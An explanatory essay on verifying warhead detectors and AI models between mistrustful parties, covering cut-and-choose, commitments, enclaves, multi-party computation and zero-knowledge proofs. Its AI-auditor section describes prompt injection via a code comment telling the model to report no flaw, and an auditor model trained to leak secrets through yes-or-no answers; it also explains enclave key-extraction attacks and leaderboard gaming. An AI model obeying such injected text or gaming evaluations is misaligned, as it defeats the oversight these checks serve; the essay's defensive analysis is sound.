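Alice can use a transparency log to check that every detector has the approved program, but she can't check the circuits this way because a physical object has no hash. For hardware, the two countries can adapt a method children use to share a cake, where one child cuts it in two and the other chooses a piece.

### Sharing a cake without a judge

*Cutting the Cake* (Bertram, Levinson and Hsu, 2023) explains why this works. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, she doesn't mind which one Bob leaves her, and Bob takes the one he prefers. Economists call this division *envy-free* because neither would rather have the other's piece. Each also gets at least half the cake's value by their own judgement.

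Alice and Bob don't have to agree on what makes a piece good. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally, but for Bob the chocolate is 70% of the cake's value. If Alice cuts between the flavours, Bob takes the chocolate and gets 70% of the value as he sees it, while Alice still gets half as she sees it.

Nobody has to supervise this, because Alice risks getting the smaller piece if she cuts unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Self-Enforcing Protocols* describes a Greek tax on antiquities that worked in a similar way. Owners declared what their antiquities were worth, and the government could either tax them on that value or buy at that price, so it was risky to declare too little. Such rules can't stop one child from taking the whole cake by force.

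Alice can get more than half if she knows what Bob likes. She puts slightly more than five-sevenths of the chocolate in one piece. Bob takes that piece because he values it at just over half of the cake, so he still gets the half that the method guarantees him. This leaves Alice the rest, which is worth about 64% of the cake to her.

Alice's reviewers could divide the detector's code into two halves that would take them equally long to read, and Bob's reviewers could choose one. Neither team could then complain about its workload. But if Bob has hidden a backdoor, his reviewers will choose the half that contains it. Dividing and choosing works for cake because a division is fair if both people are content with it, but whether a detector is rigged doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. The countries can use this method to split the hours or the bill, but they should still draw lots for who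 reads what. Drawing lots is also simpler once other states join, because it is hard to divide something among more than two people so that nobody envies another's share. Nobody had a method for three people until 1960, and one for four people, published in 2016, can take 203 cuts.

Unlike with the cake, Alice can't see which of Bob's detectors is better, so choosing doesn't help her by itself. It helps only if Bob can't predict which detector she will use and she can examine the others. If he can predict her choice, he can rig that detector and she has no protection, whereas with the cake she would still get half.

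### Who has the detector last

Before an inspection, both countries want to examine the detector in private. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) defines *certification* as the host's check that the detector won't reveal secrets, and *authentication* as the inspectors' check that its answers are true.

Whoever opens the detector last can tamper with it after the other side has finished checking. Alice could add a part that records the spectrum of Bob's warhead, and Bob could add a hidden switch that makes the detector accept a fake. Each side therefore wants to be the last to open it, but only one can be.

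New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, gave the host country a good deal of access to inspectors' equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours taking it partly apart while the inspectors watched, and stored it in its own facility between inspections. The equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. A host would have much more to gain from rigging a detector that checks actual warheads.

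MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way out at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. For Alice and Bob, it would go like this:

1. Engineers from both countries design the detector together, and each country keeps a reference copy.
2. They produce several more copies, and Bob certifies all of them.
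3. Alice's inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. Both countries seal any others as spares.
4. Alice's engineers examine the copies at home in any way they like.
5. Both countries test the chosen copy together at Bob's site.
6. They use it to inspect the warhead.

Bob has the last private access to the detector that goes into use, so Alice can't add a recorder after his check. Alice has the last access to the copies she takes home, and Bob certified them without knowing which ones she would take, so she can learn from them what the detector in use is probably like.

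She also never needs to open a detector that has measured a warhead and may still contain its secrets. Tolk (2007) says in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that inspectors can't use random selection after a system has measured a sensitive item. The examination often destroys the sample, so the countries have to make spare copies.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a similar step. The host measures each detector's sensitivity. The inspector then picks some detectors for use and takes the others home to check the host's figures. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, thought choosing equipment at the last minute could be a valuable part of verification.

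The Los Alamos plan relies on some goodwill. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both countries want the treaty to succeed. They add that either country can veto the design, and that the host of one inspection usually becomes the inspector at another, so it has a reason not to abuse its position.

### The odds with four copies

Suppose Bob certifies four detectors, and Alice's inspectors use one and send the other three to her laboratory. If he rigs one of the four, the inspectors use it 1 time in 4. If he rigs two or more, at least one rigged detector always goes to the laboratory. So if Alice's engineers can recognise any rigged detector, Bob's best plan is to rig only one, and that fails three times out of four.

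Alice's engineers may miss some kinds of rigging. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, warn that ordinary tests won't reveal a hidden feature unless someone supplies its trigger. If Bob knows a way to rig a detector that Alice's engineers can't recognise, he should use it in all four, because then he succeeds whatever the result of the draw.

The table gives the chance that the inspectors use a rigged detector and the engineers find nothing wrong with the others. For the "even chance" column, the engineers either recognise Bob's kind of rigging wherever they see it or miss it everywhere, with a 50% chance of each.

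| Detectors Bob rigs | Engineers always recognise the rigging | Even chance | Engineers never recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Making ten detectors instead of four would cut the 25% to 10%, but it wouldn't change the last row. Beyond a certain point, Alice gains more from a better laboratory than from more copies.

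Even a 25% chance of success isn't much use to Bob if he needs to cheat repeatedly. If every inspection uses four new detectors, he would get three fakes through only 1 time in 64, and ten fakes about 1 time in a million.

The draw gives no protection against a flaw in the joint design. The simplest check for Alice's engineers is whether a detector matches the design, and every detector built to a flawed design will pass. If the two countries had agreed to run Åkesson's rigged detector program, all four detectors would have contained his trick.

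*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, stresses that inspectors still have to examine the equipment chosen by lot, but can do so in a laboratory where they have enough time and the right tools. Moving the examination there means they have to make sure that nothing changes after the draw. Bob might swap the chosen detector for a rigged one overnight, or replace a rigged one with a clean one before it leaves his country. This is especially hard to prevent when the equipment is large and the site is far from the border.

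Alice must also decide whether to wait for the laboratory's results. If she waits, Bob has longer to get at the chosen detector. If she doesn't, she may find out that he cheated only after he has dismantled the fake and hidden the real warhead.

MacArthur and colleagues suggest building detectors from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to take home, though inspectors can lose track of very small ones. Their example is a neutron detector made of six plastic slabs. Suppose Bob made twelve slabs, and the inspectors used six and examined the other six. A single rigged slab would go into the detector half the time. But if Bob's trick needed three rigged slabs, all three would go in only 1 time in 11.

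Nobody has tried the whole procedure under a real treaty. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues wrote that a related project had only partly tested joint development and that the practical side of random selection was not well understood.

### Using several copies at once

Alice can improve her odds by using two of the four detectors on each warhead and accepting it only if both return yes. Assuming that her engineers recognise any rigged copy, Bob now has to rig exactly the two that she uses. Four detectors form six pairs, so his chance of success falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 6. With ten detectors, five in use and five in the laboratory, it falls to 1 in 252. But every extra detector may wrongly reject a real warhead, and Bob has to worry about one more device that might leak.

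Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, use the same arithmetic for equipment that the inspectors supply. Alice brings n copies, Bob takes n − 2 of them apart, and the remaining two go into use. They put the chance that a malicious copy escapes notice at

2 / [n(n − 1)]

which is 2.2% for ten copies. This is the chance that Bob leaves one particular pair, so it applies if Alice's trick needs two rigged copies. If she needs only one, for example to record Bob's secrets, it survives with probability 2/n, or 20%. She would have to bring 90 copies to get that down to 2.2%.

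Cryptographers use this method, called *cut-and-choose*, when two parties want to compute something from their secret data without revealing that data to each other. Bob prepares an encrypted version of the agreed program, called a *garbled circuit*, and Alice runs it. She can't tell by looking at it whether Bob encrypted the agreed program.

*Secure Computation Framework for Multiple Data Providers Against Malicious Adversaries* (2020) gives the usual steps. Bob prepares many garbled copies and sends Alice a commitment to each. She picks some at random, and he must open them for her to check. If any is wrong, she stops. Otherwise she runs the unopened copies and accepts the majority result.

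Software is much easier to copy than detectors are, so Alice can demand far better odds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, gives the chance of successful cheating as 2^−ρ for ρ copies, where ρ is at least 40. To see how such a number can arise, suppose that Alice tosses a coin for each of 40 copies to decide whether to open it or run it, and that Bob succeeds only if every copy she opens is good and every copy she runs is bad. He then has to guess all 40 tosses, and his chance of doing so is about one in a trillion.

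With a majority rule, the same number of copies protects Alice less. If she opens 20 of the 40, Bob can cheat by making just 11 bad copies. He succeeds if all 11 are among the 20 she runs, which happens about 1 time in 14,000. Preparing and sending so many copies is also slow for large programs, so later methods spread the work of checking over many computations.

### Tossing a coin without trusting the coin

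If only Bob could have rigged the detectors, Alice's inspectors could simply pick one themselves. But engineers from both countries worked on them, and Alice may have hidden a recorder in one that Bob's certification missed. She would then pick that one. Both countries therefore need a draw that neither can control, and they can make one with a commitment. They label the detectors 0 to 3 and proceed as follows:

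1. Alice secretly picks a number from 0 to 3, attaches a long random number and gives Bob a hash of the two together.
2. Bob announces a number from 0 to 3.
3. Alice reveals both of her numbers, and Bob checks that they give the same hash.
4. They add her pick to Bob's number and subtract 4 if the total is 4 or more. The result is the label of the detector they will use.

If Alice picked 3 and Bob says 2, the total is 5 and they use detector 1. Because of the commitment, neither can adjust their number to the other's. As long as one of them picks at random, every detector is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the other does. To toss a coin, they do the same with 0 and 1. The draw works for any equipment that comes in identical units, such as the optical splitters inspectors might use to copy a data centre's traffic.

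*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of commitment for the detector's reference pattern. The host stores the pattern on a punched card, and the detector displays the card's hash at every inspection, so inspectors can tell if the host has switched cards.

The coin toss has a weakness in step 3, because Alice learns the result before Bob does. If she doesn't like it, she can say she has lost her random number. If they then start again, she gets a second chance, and the probability that they use the detector she wants rises from 25% to 44%. The countries should agree beforehand that if Alice won't reveal her numbers, Bob chooses the detector. She then has a strong reason to reveal them, because Bob could choose a detector he has rigged. She should also keep a backup of her random number, since under this rule Bob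 would choose even if she lost it by accident.

The countries should also divide the unused detectors between them. If Alice got all three, nobody would find a recorder that her own engineers had hidden in one of them. But giving Bob one of the three lowers Alice's chance of receiving a particular detector that he has rigged from 75% to 50%.

### Electronics simple enough to examine

The draw is of little use if Alice's engineers can't recognise a rigged detector, so the countries should build the detectors from parts that people can fully understand. Kouzes and colleagues suggested that an older processor might be better than a newer one with many unnecessary features. Geelhood and colleagues recommended using little or no operating system. They added that if inspectors can't establish that a measuring system is credible, it would be cheaper to take the host's word for what is in the container.

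Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a detector around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have worked out its entire circuit from photographs. A processor this limited has little room for a hidden program. Its designers in the 1970s are also unlikely to have planted a flaw to compromise a warhead detector that nobody had yet thought of.

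The detector's software takes up about 4,000 bytes, and a measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels Kütt and Glaser expect in an inspection. They measured a radioactive cobalt source 150 times, then measured the same source with a little caesium added another 150 times. The detector clearly distinguished the two. Glaser and colleagues used a similar detector to measure a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and every measurement matched the reference pattern.

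However, manufacturers still make the 6502, so someone could produce a rigged version of the old design today. Kütt and Glaser planned either to compare chips with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope or to establish the chips' age. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which inspectors buy parts anonymously so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. He also advises buying enough critical parts for all future inspections at once, if possible from a single production batch.

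Kowitt and colleagues used a device with no processor. It has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for engineers to X-ray or test individually. The device sends a beam of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive in each of two short periods. Uranium-235, the kind used in weapons, absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one period but few of those in the other. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the statistical uncertainty. Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal that could reveal a secret.

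The device has so far told apart only simple pieces of uranium, and the researchers haven't tested it with plutonium or with a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. Someone could still substitute a rigged part in the factory or during shipping. Inspectors would also have to check the neutron source, the sensor and its power supply, which aren't among the 500 parts.

### Testing a detector for tampering

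Alice may also want to know whether Bob changed a detector while he had it. Vavrek and colleagues developed a test for this, which they call *differential fuzz testing*, that doesn't require opening the detector. Before handing it over, the inspectors measure a known radioactive source many times with randomly chosen settings, which they keep secret. When they get the detector back, they repeat the measurements with the same settings and compare the results.

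Radiation readings always vary a little, so two sets are never identical. The researchers therefore gave each pair of readings a score, which should be about 1 if the two differ only by chance. They tested this on a gamma-ray detector with two kinds of tampering, taking 100 30-second readings each time.

| Tampering | Score that raises an alarm | Alarms before tampering | Alarms after tampering |
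|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10% to the count between 2 and 3 pm | Above 2 | 0 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Adjusts the count towards an expected total | Above 4 | 1 of 100, probably a false alarm | 70 of 100 |

With the first kind of tampering, Bob could remove a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material and have the detector make up the difference during the inspection. The test exposed this because the random settings included the detector's clock, and about a third of them set it between 2 and 3 pm. A hash of the detector's program would not have changed, because the researchers had altered a separate software library that the program uses.

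They had to raise the alarm threshold for the second test, probably because conditions such as temperature had affected the sensor. They repeated the readings within a few hours and in the same place. The detector might well give more false alarms after a month in another country.

A cleverer attacker could evade the test. All the readings were taken from radioactive caesium, so a program that cheats only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium would have behaved normally. Inspectors could test with those materials instead, but bringing them to an inspection is much harder. The test also reveals less if the detector returns only a yes or a no, as Alice and Bob's does, because a small change in the count may not change the answer.

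Bob is also unlikely to return a detector that has measured a real warhead, so the inspectors would have to repeat the readings before the inspection and guard the detector from then until they use it.

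## Examining code and models that may not be shown

Bob lets Alice's engineers take a spare detector apart, but he may not let them inspect everything. Suppose he replaces match() with a neural network trained on spectra of his own warheads. The weights might reveal something about the warheads' design, so he refuses to hand them over. Alice also wants to test the network on fakes she has designed without showing them to Bob, because he could train the network to reject those fakes and accept others.

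Each of the obvious arrangements leaves either Alice or Bob unprotected. If Bob sends Alice the weights, she can copy them. If she sends her tests to his computer, he can read them. If he runs the tests himself and reports the results, she can't tell whether he ran them.

AI companies and the organisations that evaluate their models both have material they are reluctant to share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives their owners a strong reason to guard the weights. Evaluators guard their questions because they may end up in a model's training data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that a test of a model's knowledge of biological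 weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

Alice and Bob can still run the test in three main ways. They can use a computer whose operator can't see its work, split the calculation between them so that neither sees the other's data, or have Bob prove mathematically that he ran the test correctly.

### A computer that signs for what it runs

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory and can sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

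If Alice and Bob have agreed on a test program, they can use an enclave as follows:

1. *Measurement.* As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The result is a set of hashes covering everything from the start-up software to the test program.
2. *Attestation.* Alice sends the enclave a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes. Bob does the same with a random number of his own.
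3. *Release.* Each of them compares the hashes with those of the software they approved. If everything matches, Alice sends her tests and Bob sends his weights, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the second step as

σ = Sign(hash of the code, random number)

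where σ is the attestation and only the chip has the key needed to produce it. The random number stops Bob from sending Alice an old attestation from a time when the machine was running honest software. The signed statement also includes a public key that the enclave has just created. Alice encrypts her tests with that key, so that only the software she has checked can read them.

Alice and Bob need reproducible builds to link these hashes to the source they approved. They can't rebuild the processor's lowest layers, such as its microcode, because the manufacturer keeps the source secret. They have to trust the manufacturer for those layers, though they can refuse to use a chip that runs outdated versions of them.

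Approving the source code is difficult if the program that runs Bob's network is also secret. Trask and colleagues suggest that he could black out the sensitive parts. The software in the enclave would check that those parts use only approved functions, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere, so Alice knows that the hidden code can't copy her tests.

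She still has to make sure that the approved program does what she wants. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's enclaves, states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the connections between chips. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the computing overhead at less than 5%. *Attestable Audits* (2025), however, reports a high cost for its prototype, which ran on ordinary processors, and estimates that even a version with suitable GPUs would cost about five times as much as an unprotected test.

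### An AI auditor that answers yes or no

Alice may also have questions that no fixed test can answer. Suppose Bob keeps the detector's source code secret, and Alice wants to know whether the detector can ever return "yes" without comparing the spectra. A language model could analyze the code inside an enclave and send her only the answer.

The two countries first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step and the output, including the exact wording of the question. Both sign it, and the enclave refuses to run any plan that lacks either signature. For Alice's question, the plan might be:

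1. Bob sends his source code to the enclave, encrypted.
2. An ordinary program checks that the code matches the hash he committed to earlier.
3. The language model reads the code and answers the agreed question.
4. Another ordinary program turns the answer into a 1 for "flaw" or a 0 for "no flaw" and deletes everything else.

The last step protects Bob even if the model misbehaves. Duddu and He found that running a model in an enclave isn't enough to protect secrets, because the model can reveal them in its answers. Here, each run can reveal at most one bit. The bits add up, as they did with the original detector, so the plan has to limit how often Alice may ask. It should also release the answer at a fixed time and treat a crash as a 1, or she might learn something from how long the run took or whether it finished.

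Even a single-bit result can reveal something about Bob's code. If Alice supplies the model and Bob can't examine it, she could train it to report a flaw whenever his code uses a technique she is curious about. Bob would deny the flaw, perhaps successfully, but she would have learned that he uses the technique. They could make this harder by using a model whose weights are public, although Bob still couldn't rule out such a trick by reading them. They could also use five models from five countries and report a flaw only if at least three find one. A single rigged model could then trigger a report only if at least two others also found a flaw.

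If the model is public, however, Bob can test attacks on his own copy. He can add a comment to his code telling the model to report no flaw, an attack known as *prompt injection*, and reword it until it works. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which describes a similar auditor with yes-or-no answers, accepts that its model will read such comments but notes that they will remain in a signed transcript. This would deter Bob only if someone he can't control may read the transcript later. The countries could also choose the model at random from several public ones after Bob has committed to his code, so that he would need a comment that works on all of them.

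*Agentic Witnessing* also shows how easily an auditor can depend on something outside the enclave. Its prototype relied on outside AI services, though the paper predicts that AI companies will soon offer models that run in protected hardware.

Honest mistakes are likely too, so the plan needs an appeals process. If the model reports a flaw that isn't there, Bob can send the enclave an explanation or propose a more precise question, which Alice must approve. He might abuse this by rewording his explanation until the model accepts it. The enclave should record every failed appeal in a public log, where a long list of them would look suspicious. If appeals work well, the countries can use a model that raises more false alarms but misses fewer flaws.

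Alice still can't check the model's claim that there is a flaw, because she can't see the code. The plan can fix this by asking the model for an input that triggers the flaw. An ordinary program in the enclave then runs Bob's code on that input and reports a flaw only if the code returns yes for a fake, so the report doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

A 0 remains weak evidence. The best models Yang and colleagues tested missed about a quarter of the flaws in ordinary code, even though they could read everything and explain their answers. The auditor may also lack information it needs, such as how another part of Bob's system uses the result of match().

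### Trials with AI companies

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an enclave that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tried out together in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its secret models, and AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset in place of its secret tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

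Both sides first provided made-up versions of their files so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real ones. Staff at both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher received the result. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

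The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it didn't put any secrets at risk because both files were public and the researcher could see the model's full design. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed the main goal of protecting two organisations' confidential files.

Google DeepMind came closer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of one of the company's commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with two outside evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. The announcement says the evaluators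 couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

According to the technical report by Trask and colleagues, Google's software included proprietary code that would have been too much work to replace, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the software or restrict it to the approved list of functions. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because Google uses private signing keys to make them. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

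AVERI knew about the unreadable code and accepted the arrangement. That is reasonable between partners who mainly want to prevent accidental leaks, but Alice couldn't accept such an arrangement from Bob. According to Trask and colleagues, enclaves are safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave, so a dishonest company in its position would have needed much less outside help.

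Harack thinks AI companies and government institutes could already use this approach on a large scale for commercial models. But the manufacturers didn't design it to withstand attacks by the United States or China, and he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from either country.

### Breaking an enclave for under $1,000

Research published since 2025 supports that warning. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that extracted the keys Intel processors need to produce valid attestations. Experts had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

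The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An eavesdropper can't read the data but can recognise it when it appears again. The researchers used this as follows:

1. They put a small device called an *interposer* between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through.
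2. They changed the operating system so that the data they wanted would be on that module.
3. They waited for Intel's software to sign something. To make a signature, the software works through a secret number piece by piece, and for each piece it looks up a value in a table that it has just written to memory.
4. They compared the encrypted values that the software read with those it had written. From the matches they could tell which entries it had looked up, which gave them the secret number and then the signing key.

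A single signature was enough, and it worked on machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date. If Bob had such a key, he could produce an attestation for any program on any computer. Alice would check the signature, see the right hashes and send her secret tests to a machine where Bob could read everything.

The researchers also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. On recent AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside an enclave, although AMD had added a feature meant to stop similar attacks.

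TEE.fail was the third such attack in about two months. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. The paper traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the repeating encryption, which manufacturers can fix only by changing the processor itself.

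The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop someone with physical access. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope and that it planned no fix. It repeated this four weeks later in its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also said such attacks were out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). After the two earlier attacks, Intel had pointed out that a setting on some of its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It had also told users to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

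Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Intel considers full protection too expensive for now. Stronger encryption was practical when enclaves protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, but servers may need to encrypt terabytes. Nvidia told him that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs. He also found that many companies, including Nvidia, had described enclaves as safe from people with physical access.

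Some later attacks need no soldering. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. In Fabricked, an attack reported by Tom's Hardware, a dishonest cloud company alters the machine's start-up software so that it doesn't lock certain memory settings. The company can then read protected data and forge attestations. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a third attack, in which the cloud operator infers secrets from the order in which a program uses memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines.

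All this matters more to Alice and Bob than to most cloud customers, because one of the two countries would probably own the machine, while a thief would have to break into a data centre. Bob could use his own machine to read Alice's tests and forge the result, and Alice could use hers to steal his weights. Chuang and colleagues recommend trusting only particular processors in places known to be secure. For rivals, that would mean a building they guard together, and possibly hardware that neither of them supplied.

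Using several manufacturers' chips would make results harder to forge but Bob's weights easier to leak. Suppose each of three manufacturers' enclaves has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. If Alice accepts a result only when all three agree, Bob can forge it only if all three are broken, which has a 0.1% chance. But each enclave needs a copy of his weights, so the chance that at least one can leak them rises to 27%. *Attestable Audits* describes the same trade-off. The 0.1% is too optimistic because enclaves can fail together, as when TEE.fail undermined those of Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

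### Calculating with numbers that nobody sees

*Secure multi-party computation* avoids special hardware. Alice and Bob each use their own computer and exchange messages that look random. The basic method is to split a secret number into two shares, neither of which reveals anything about the number on its own.

Suppose Alice's number is 34 and Bob's is 29. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every result. Alice picks 81 at random, gives it to Bob and keeps 53, because 81 + 53 = 134, which ends in 34. Bob picks 60 at random, gives it to Alice and keeps 69, because 60 + 69 = 129. Each then adds the two shares they hold.

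| | Alice's share | Bob's share | Last two digits of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's number | 53 | 81 | 34 |
| Bob's number | 60 | 69 | 29 |
| Sum | 13 | 50 | 63 |

The shares of the sum, 13 and 50, add up to 63, which is 34 + 29. Neither party has seen the other's number, because each received only a random share of it.

If they now revealed the 63, Alice could subtract her 34 and learn Bob's number. So they keep the sum in shares, continue the calculation and reveal only the final answer. For the original detector, that answer would be whether the difference between the spectra is below the threshold.

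Multiplication is harder. To multiply the two secret numbers, Alice and Bob have to multiply 53 + 81 by 60 + 69. Alice can work out 53 × 60 and Bob can work out 81 × 69, but 53 × 69 and 81 × 60 each need one share from Alice and one from Bob. They can still compute the result using shares of random numbers prepared in advance, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication. Comparing two numbers takes many such steps.

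This is manageable for match(), which needs only a few multiplications for each number in the spectrum. A language model with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word). Duddu and He report that cryptographic methods of running language models privately take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take almost 17 hours, and 1,000 such answers, one after another, would take nearly two years.

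The simplest versions also assume that both sides follow the rules. If Bob might send false shares, the countries need extra checks, such as the cut-and-choose method for garbled circuits. Those checks can make him calculate correctly, but he could still use the wrong weights by supplying a harmless network that he never intends to install.

### Proving a result about a hidden model

Alice can at least make Bob choose his network before he sees her tests. He commits to the weights, she sends the tests, and he returns the results with a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed network produced them. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

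Suppose a tiny network has two secret weights, 4 and 3. It scores an object by multiplying the first reading by 4 and the second by 3, then adding the results. If Alice's test object has readings 1 and 2, its score is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 10.

Bob can't use an ordinary hash as the commitment, because Alice couldn't do arithmetic with it. For each weight w, he instead picks a random number r, calculates 2^w × 3^r, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. He picks 2 for the first weight and 3 for the second:

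| Secret weight | Random number | Calculation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2^4 × 3^2 = 144 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2^3 × 3^3 = 216 | 9 |

Multiplying these commitments adds the numbers inside them. The readings are 1 and 2, so Alice uses the first commitment once and the second twice. She gets 6 × 9 × 9 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. This remainder is a commitment to the correct score, and she computed it without knowing the weights.

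Bob then reveals the score, 10, and the matching combination of his random numbers, 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. Alice calculates 2^10 × 3^8 = 6,718,464, divides by 23 and also gets a remainder of 3, so she accepts the score. She still can't tell whether the weights are 4 and 3, 2 and 4, or 6 and 2. With numbers this small, Bob could easily find a false score that also gives 3, but nobody knows how to do this with the enormous numbers used in practice.

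If Alice tests a second object with different readings, she can work out both weights from the two scores. This leak comes from the scores, not the proof, so Bob should reveal less. He can use a more elaborate proof to show that a score is above a threshold, or that the network rejected at least 990 of 1,000 fakes, without revealing the exact scores.

For a real network, Bob has to turn the whole calculation into a huge set of equations and prove that they all hold. Alice can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes far longer than running the network. Duddu and He's figure of hundreds of seconds per token covers zero-knowledge proofs as well as multi-party computation.

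The other drawback is that Bob has to see the tests to run them. He can't change the network in response, since he has already committed to it. But he can train the next version on those tests, so Alice needs new ones for each version.

| | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | The model and the tests | The model and the tests | The model only |
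| What it proves | Which program ran and what it returned | That the result is correct for whatever each side supplied, if the method includes checks against cheating | That the committed model gave this result |
| What the parties must trust | The chip manufacturer, whoever holds the machine and all the software inside | Their own computers and the mathematics | Their own computers and the mathematics |
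| Cost for a language model | From a few per cent extra to several times as much | Hundreds of seconds per token | Hundreds of seconds per token |

The two countries can run a small program like match() with multi-party computation, which avoids having to trust anybody's chips. For a large AI model, only an enclave is fast enough today, so they have to focus on guarding the machine.

### A correct test of the wrong model

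Whichever method they choose, Alice learns only how one set of weights performed on one set of tests. Bob can pass with a network that works as claimed and then install a different one in the detector.

To prevent this, the detector has to show at every inspection that it has loaded the weights she tested. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests tying an audit to the hash of the audited code, so that any later attestation with the same hash shows that the code has passed. The detector would then need an enclave, and Bob would hold it between inspections. Even a genuine attestation covers only the machine that produced it. If an AI company attests ten servers and answers its customers from an eleventh, the audit gives those customers no assurance about the code they are using.

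An owner can also pass a test by trying often enough. Trask and colleagues mention an AI company that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. That score would have misled readers even with a valid zero-knowledge proof attached. Alice should require Bob to register every test in a public log before he runs it, and to report every result.

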